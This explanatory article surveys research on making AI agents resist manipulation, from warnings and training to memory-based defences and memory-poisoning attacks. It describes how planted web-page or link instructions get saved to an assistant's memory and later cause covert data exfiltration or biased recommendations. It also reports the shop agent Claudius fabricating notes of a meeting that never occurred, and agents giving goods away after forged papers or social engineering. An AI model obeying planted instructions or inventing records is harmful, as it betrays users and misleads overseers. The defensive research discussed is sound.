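Harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average when Kanaan and colleagues didn't ask the models for a rating, with increases of 27 points for the scam-like notices and 7 for logistics. Reminding a model of its own rating lowered harmful actions by another 16 points. The models had often formed a useful judgement but didn't use it until prompted. Asking for a rating first in a safety test can therefore make a model look safer than it would be in ordinary use.

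### What a warning changes

The 44-word warning said that fraudsters often use messages about urgent deadlines, account verification or fees, and that the model should verify such claims through an independent official channel. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without the warning, then with it. The d′ values come from applying the standard formula to the two rates.

| Model | False notices acted on | Genuine notices acted on | d′ |
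|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75%, 53% | 96%, 78% | 1.1, 0.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83%, 79% | 99%, 97% | 1.4, 1.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99%, 97% | 100%, 100% | – |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72%, 52% | 99%, 92% | 1.7, 1.4 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29%, 7% | 89%, 48% | 1.8, 1.4 |

Compared with an unrelated message, the warning significantly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen3-14B. But d′ fell in all four models for which it could be calculated. None of these drops is conclusive by itself, since each rate comes from only 196 notices. The simple difference between the two rates widened for Llama and both Gemma models, which suggests they acted more selectively. Overall, the evidence that the warning made models more selective is weak, and for Gemini both measures count against it.

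The warning made all five models better at rating genuine notices as more trustworthy than false ones, but their actions didn't become more selective to match.

One reason may be that none of the simulated tools let a model check a claim. A model that followed the warning's advice could only decline and leave the checking to the user, which would also block genuine requests. The logistics notices were especially hard because a model couldn't use anything it had learned to determine whether a fictional office had moved. In Kwon's experiment on file access, by contrast, a reliable staff directory let three models make the right decisions again.

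Two longer messages added a misleading example and a refutation to the warning, as psychologists do in inoculation. Neither worked better than the plain warning on any of the five models, even when the examples had the same format as the attacks. Students in McGuire's research likewise gained little from refutations alone when they faced new arguments in the same session.

A smaller, earlier experiment by Kanaan and colleagues had more mixed results. It used 20 notices and a short worked example that named the tricks in a false demand to reconfirm voter registration.

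| Model | Treatment | False notices acted on | Genuine notices acted on | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 77% | 98% | 1.3 |
| | Warning | 44% | 91% | 1.5 |
| | Warning with worked example | 23% | 90% | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 52% | 79% | 0.8 |
| | Warning | 20% | 44% | 0.7 |
| | Warning with worked example | 32% | 60% | 0.7 |

The worked example seems to have helped Gemma-2-27B tell the notices apart, while both treatments mostly made Llama less likely to take any kind of action. On the smaller Gemma model, the example added nothing to the warning. The same message can help one model tell the notices apart and only make another less willing to act, so a developer would have to test it on each model.

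### Training on labelled falsehoods

Kanaan and colleagues also trained two models on 249 false notices, paired with refusals, and 249 genuine notices, paired with the requested actions. A control version of each model received the same amount of training, but only on genuine notices. They then tested the models on 204 real attacks and 203 genuine requests that were not in the training data. The table gives the percentage of attacks and of genuine requests that each version acted on.

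| Model and test | Attacks: untrained | Attacks: genuine only | Attacks: both kinds | Genuine: untrained | Genuine: genuine only | Genuine: both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 77.5 | 97.2 | 27.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 96.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 92.2 | 97.9 | 70.9 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 86.8 | 98.7 | 15.5 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 83.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 93.6 | 98.7 | 43.8 | 97.5 | 99.5 | 99.0 |

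The control versions are the most relevant to accumulated experience. They had practised only on honest requests, and they acted on nearly every attack, more often than before the training. An agent whose records contain only successful routine jobs might develop the same habit, although this experiment changed the models' parameters and didn't test stored records.

Training on both kinds of notice made the models better at telling attacks from genuine requests. With the rating question, d′ rose from 1.2 to 2.4 for Llama and from 0.8 to 2.0 for Gemma. Without the question, both models acted on many more attacks, and Llama's results varied so much across three training runs that it may not have improved on the control version at all. Adding an inoculation message after training reduced harmful actions further, but correct actions on genuine requests fell to 76% for Llama and 72% for Gemma.

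The genuine notices may also have been too easy to recognise. In one training pair, the false notice gives students until 5 p.m. to reapply for financial aid or lose it, while the genuine notice invites them to register for a volunteer fair. A model could do well on such pairs by refusing anything that combines a deadline with a threat. It would also refuse a real last call for financial aid applications, but the experiment's tests included few, if any, genuine notices like that.

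Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, trained models on false claims about the world instead of notices. They paired each of 1,611 claims that fact-checkers had rejected with a correction, then mixed them with about 30,600 ordinary questions and answers, so that the falsehoods made up 5% of the training examples. They call this method model immunization. The claims must be labeled as false, because training on documents that present a falsehood as true can give a model a lasting false belief, as Slocum and colleagues showed.

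Across four small models, the average rejection rate for 200 new false claims rose from 46% to 76%. In one model, raising the dose from 5% to 20% increased the rejection rate from 79% to 85% but lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 57.9 to 55.2.

The protection partly extended to other subjects. A model trained only on health falsehoods rejected 84% of new false health claims, 62% of political ones and 69% of scientific ones. The untrained models in the main test already rejected 42% to 51% of false claims, so the gain on unfamiliar subjects may have been modest.

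Raza and colleagues counted how many false claims the models rejected but don't report how many true claims they rejected, so part of the gain may come from a general distrust of claims. The models also improved by 12 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. They therefore avoided more familiar errors, but might still reject a surprising true claim. Raza and colleagues name excessive refusal as an open problem.

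### Warnings about an author's intent

Some warnings focus on why a text was written. Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026), in *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, first had a model check a text for five malicious aims, such as undermining public institutions or promoting anti-scientific views. They then warned the model that the text might hide malicious intent, showed it the analysis it had written, and asked whether the text was disinformation.

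The performance measure, F1, combines the share of disinformation that a model catches with the share of the items it flags that are actually disinformation. Averaged over five models and three ways of asking, F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.78 in English. For articles published after the models' training cutoffs, it rose from 0.79 to 0.85, so recognising familiar stories can't explain the whole gain. In six other languages, the average improvement was about 20%.

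But F1 can rise without better discrimination. Suppose a third of the articles are disinformation, and a model flags 60% of them and 5% of the honest ones. Its F1 is 0.71. If its threshold for flagging drops while d′ stays the same, it might flag 80% of the disinformation and about 15% of the honest articles. F1 then rises to 0.77, almost the same gain as in the experiment, although the number of honest articles wrongly flagged has tripled.

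In this example the total number of correct judgements barely changes. Modzelewski and colleagues found a significant improvement in correct judgements in nearly all their comparisons, so suspicion alone probably doesn't explain their result. But they asked models only to classify texts, and Kanaan and colleagues found that better judgements often don't lead to safer actions.

Analysing intent may be most useful when a model can't easily refute the evidence. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models invent support for false claims and revise it until it no longer conflicted with well-known facts. This evidence raised the belief scores of seven models by 93% on average. GPT-5's score for the subtlest claims rose from 1.9 to 3.9 on a five-point scale. As a defence, a separate model inferred the purpose of the evidence and passed on a warning. Wan and colleagues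 report that this consistently reduced the rise in belief. The warning would count as improving discrimination between true and false claims only if it also left belief in well-supported true claims intact.

### Lessons from past attacks

An agent can also carry its own lessons about manipulation in memory. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues tested this with seven agents running a simulated chemical laboratory, one of them controlled by an attacker. They gave the agents a made-up memory of safely refusing a malicious instruction. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the laboratory avoided an explosion in 76.7% of runs without the memory and 83.3% with it. The figure was 90.0% when the memory also described warning the other agents.

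These percentages could come from as few as 30 runs each, so the differences may be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the defences make agents less cooperative. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that agents accepted about 87% of unusual but harmless requests both with and without the memories. But Peigné and colleagues conclude that their defences, which also included general safety instructions, tended to reduce cooperation.

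Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAntibody*, built an agent that learns from attacks it has encountered. Suppose a user asks the agent to handle requests for a report, and someone outside the company asks for a copy. Sending it fits the task, but the user wants to approve anything that leaves the company and hasn't told the agent. If the user marks sending the report as harmful, the system writes a lesson describing what the sender tried to get the agent to do, how they tried, and how this related to the task. The lesson leaves out names and addresses. If the user later marks a refusal as mistaken, the system narrows the lesson.

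When a new message matches a lesson, the system can remove the suspicious part, block a single action, change the plan or ask the user. The table shows averages over four models on three sets of tasks. The third set, LatentBoundaryBench, consists of cases like the one with the report. "Starter lessons" are a few general rules that volunteers wrote before the tests without seeing any attacks.

| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded: no defence, learned lessons, starter lessons added | Tasks completed when nobody attacked: no defence, learned lessons, starter lessons added |
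|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 37%, 4%, 1% | 83%, 77%, 77% |
| AgentDyn | 37%, 9%, 4% | 63%, 63%, 52% |
| LatentBoundaryBench | 89%, 3%, 0.3% | 98%, 96%, 97% |

Learned lessons stopped most attacks with little loss of performance on ordinary work. On LatentBoundaryBench, this is good evidence that agents got better at telling attacks from legitimate requests, because both fitted the task and used the same tool, so general distrust would have blocked both. The starter lessons, which were written in advance, stopped more attacks but lowered ordinary performance on AgentDyn by 11 points, perhaps because they were less specific than lessons learned from real mistakes.

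The protection grew with experience. The agent started with an empty library, and the cumulative share of attacks that succeeded fell from 35% after the first five attacks to 6% after 80. By then the library held only two or three lessons on average, and the agent was mostly reusing them.

The form of the lesson also mattered. When Weng and colleagues stored the exact text of past attacks instead of a general description, every attack in LatentBoundaryBench succeeded against one model, compared with 2.5% with the full system. This broadly fits Xu and colleagues' argument about memory and unfamiliar combinations.

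These results still depend on a user who correctly marks what went wrong, up to ten times for each kind of feedback. The later attacks also came from the same collections as the earlier ones. *Membrane* is a better test of new kinds of attack, although it deals with disguised harmful requests rather than false claims. It built a memory from five kinds of attack and tested it on a sixth, first with the memory fixed and then while it kept learning. The table gives the two results in that order for tasks that agents carry out.

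| New kind of attack | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested instructions | 31.2%, 1.8% | 7.4%, 13.0% | 1.9, 3.2 |
| Altered characters | 33.0%, 6.5% | 8.0%, 17.6% | 1.8, 2.4 |
| Persuasive wording | 73.9%, 34.5% | 5.1%, 17.0% | 1.0, 1.4 |
| Search over many versions | 27.8%, 14.3% | 9.1%, 15.1% | 1.9, 2.1 |
| Repeated rewording | 42.0%, 23.2% | 4.0%, 10.7% | 2.0, 2.0 |
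| Strategies that improve over time | 53.4%, 39.9% | 4.5%, 9.4% | 1.6, 1.6 |

With more experience, the system let through fewer harmful requests of every kind, but it also refused more harmless ones. Its ability to tell the two apart (d′) improved most for nested instructions and altered characters, which leave visible traces in the text. For the last two kinds in the table, d′ stayed the same, so the system mostly became more cautious.

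The researchers report that a memory built from one kind of attack kept 88% of its score when they tested it on another, falling from 79.0 to 69.5 on agents' tasks. This percentage overstates how well the protection transferred. The score combines the share of attacks blocked with the share of harmless requests allowed. In a separate test, a full memory raised this score by only 10.7 points over an empty one, so a loss of 9.5 points could cancel most of the benefit. For chatbots without tools, the loss was 12 points against a benefit of about 33, so most of the benefit probably carried over.

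Each lesson in *Membrane* pairs an attack with a similar request that the system should allow. When the researchers stopped the system from learning from these pairs, it refused 26% of harmless agent tasks, up from 6%, and let slightly more attacks through. The harmless requests came from prepared data, but a working agent would have to find or write its own. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) warns that attackers can plant false experience in such memories.

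From a lesson with a counterpart, the purchasing assistant would learn not to drop a supplier because of an unverified web page, but to act when the certifying body's own register shows that the certificate has lapsed. It could then act on a true notice, which it would miss under a rule to ignore every report of a lapse.

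## What has been seen in systems people use

Companies are already trying to plant memories in the AI assistants that people use every day, but it is much less clear how often they succeed. The public evidence is mostly failed or untraced attempts, staged demonstrations, and some closely watched agents that run small shops.

### Links that ask an assistant to remember

In February, Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Some company websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

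Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for adding such buttons was already available, and it was marketed as a way to make AI assistants more likely to cite a site.

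These figures count distinct requests, not messages or victims. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the request, or whether anyone later got different advice. It published search queries that companies can use to find employees who clicked, but no results from running them. Its story about a finance chief who signs a contract on a manipulated assistant's advice is hypothetical, and its example of a stored memory uses a fictional website. Microsoft says the requests' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour reported in its own assistant, Copilot.

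Assistants probably stored some of these requests, since the deployed assistants tested in *Hidden in Memory* stored almost every planted memory. But Microsoft's data can't show whether assistants with longer histories resisted them better.

The links could also get past the authority labels that worked well for Zhan and colleagues. A request filled in by a link reaches the assistant as the user's own message, so their rules would give it full authority unless the software recorded that the user had only clicked a link.

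### Demonstrations by security firms

Security firms have set up their own systems to show how a planted memory could do harm. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant with Amazon's tools for making agents. A user gave the assistant a link to a hostile web page. When the session ended, the model that summarised it saved the page's hidden instructions in memory. In a later session, the assistant booked a trip as usual but secretly sent the booking details to an outside server.

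The demonstration shows that an agent can read a page in one session and act on it in a later one, but it doesn't give a success rate. Unit 42 had left Amazon's optional protections off, and Amazon says turning them on prevents the attack. A longer history might not have protected the agent, because this kind of agent loads its saved summaries into every new session, as Letta does with its core memory.

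*Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan's August 2026 article for the security company Forcepoint, tells a similar, invented story about an assistant that recommends a fake booking service a month after reading a web page. The article includes a short program that contains no language model. Its "vulnerable agent" repeats any matching memory because Faizan wrote it to do so. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes the work as a threat model, although its headline sounds like a finding about real agents.

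Faizan's proposed defence is more relevant to the effects of experience because it compares new memories with old ones. A new memory gets 40 risk points if it contradicts a stored record, 30 if it introduces an unfamiliar company or contact, 30 if it is worded as a request for the agent to remember something, and 20 if it changes sensitive information, such as vendor or payment details. The software holds contradictory memories until the user confirms them.

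This would stop the purchasing assistant from immediately accepting the competitor's claim. But a true notice from the certifying body would also get 60 points before its source was considered, because it contradicts the March check and changes vendor information. An agent with more records will find more contradictions, so under this scheme experience makes it slower to accept new claims, true or false.

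Confirmed attacks on real users are harder to document. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), a November overview, opens with a warning from Forcepoint instead of a known attack. But the lack of well-known victims is only weak evidence of safety, because someone whose assistant recommends the wrong supplier may have no reason to suspect the assistant's memory.

Retelling can also distort the few available numbers. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that refers to more than 50 companies, but that figure is apparently the number of requests.

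### A shopkeeper that kept giving discounts

Long-running agents provide another kind of evidence, because the same people can try to trick them repeatedly. One of the best known, nicknamed Claudius, runs a small shop in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic set it up with Andon Labs, which tests how well AI agents run businesses. Claudius chose products, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. It also had tools for keeping notes, because its full history wouldn't fit in its context.

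Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes about a month in early 2025 when Claudius, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in the company's office. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic concluded that Claudius didn't reliably learn from its mistakes, and called learning and memory substantial challenges.

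Claudius also created false records when no one was manipulating it. On 1 April, after claiming to be a human who would deliver products in person, it wrote notes about a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. According to the notes, the team had explained that someone had modified Claudius to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave this explanation to employees and then returned to normal, so the false record may have helped to end its false claims to be human.

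In December, a second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), described a much healthier business, in which weeks with losses had become rare and Claudius usually set profitable prices. But employees could still fool it. During a vote on a name for a new manager agent, one employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name, and Claudius believed it. The vote became so confused that Claudius announced a human employee had won the job of chief executive.

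Claudius and its manager also accepted true corrections. They were ready to agree to a fixed price for onions they would buy months later, but the manager cancelled the plan after an employee told them that American law bans such contracts.

### Three weeks with journalists

In late 2025, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists test two versions of Claudius. Joanna Stern described the results in the Journal article *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), which To Vima republished.

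The first version of Claudius, which again ran on Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while it had only a few customers. It became easier to manipulate after nearly 70 journalists gained access. One of them used more than 140 messages to persuade it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared everything free for a day. Another invented a company rule that required it to stop charging, and it cut all prices to zero.

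The second version had a newer model, Sonnet 4.5, and a manager agent. For a while it rejected requests for lower prices. Then a journalist gave it forged board papers purporting to suspend all for-profit sales, and both agents accepted them.

Both versions therefore became easier to manipulate as their histories grew. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context may have filled up, making it lose track of its goals and rules. But the journalists were also gaining experience, and many more of them were trying to trick the first version by the end. The forged papers may also have been more convincing than earlier tricks. Showing the same papers to a fresh copy of Claudius would have helped separate these explanations.

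### Why the office shop improved

Claudius became harder to talk into bad deals in Anthropic's office, but almost everything about the shop had changed between the two reports.

| What changed | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Newer models (Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) | Not measured separately |
| Required checks of prices and delivery times | Higher prices and more realistic promises; among the most effective changes |
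| Records of customers and purchase costs | Not measured separately, though Claudius could now see what it had paid for its stock |
| A manager agent | About 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits |
| Better instructions | Fewer unwise discounts |
| More experienced customers | Less pressure for deals, as employees began to tire of asking |

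The manager probably did little to help. It approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused, and Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money despite the manager. In *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space interview, the founders of Andon Labs recall that the manager was strict at first but would agree to an exception after Claudius described a customer's difficult situation.

Anthropic compares the required checks to institutional memory because they help an agent avoid familiar mistakes. People based these checks on lessons they learned from the first phase and built them into the agent's instructions, which is different from an agent becoming more resistant through its own records.

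The founders also credit newer models, saying that with the latest Sonnet model, Claudius is better at not setting prices too low and needs a manager less to control them. Their simulated business test, Vending-Bench, offers some support. Early models often broke down before the end of the simulated year, while newer ones consistently complete it. The newer models hadn't spent months running the same shop, so accumulated records can't explain the difference. But Andon Labs also revised the test during that time, and completing the year doesn't show that a model resists manipulation.

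The change in customers alone could make an agent look more resistant. If half of all tricks work and the share of customers who try one falls from 40% to 10%, successful tricks fall from 20 to 5 per 100 customers, even though the agent is as easy to trick as before.

Claudius's history can show that a particular trick worked and which messages led to its success. But without a count of all attempts, it can't show how often tricks succeed. It also can't isolate the effect of experience, as controlled comparisons of empty and filled memories can.

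Incident databases don't provide these rates either. The AI Incident Database includes The Wall Street Journal's experiment, even though Anthropic had arranged it to find the agent's weaknesses.

### Newer agents and unreliable records

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes Lukas Petersson, chief executive of Andon Labs, as doubting that humans could now run the machine much better. Petersson is praising how well the business runs, which depends on having honest customers as well as on resisting dishonest ones.

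Another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, resisted a forgery without a long history to draw on. About 25 journalists at Fortune tested it shortly before a conference. It refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead that presented a request as officially approved. The Wall Street Journal's version of Claudius had accepted forged papers, but those were used to request free goods. Vendo may have refused because of what the journalists wanted, without recognising that the letter was fake.

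Vendo was less reliable at keeping its own records. Faced with dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference. An agent that later relied on those notes could reject a true complaint about a missing delivery, even though nobody had tried to deceive it.

An accurate record helps only if the agent uses it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Luna, an agent that manages a shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs. Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but first needed a reminder of a policy it had written.
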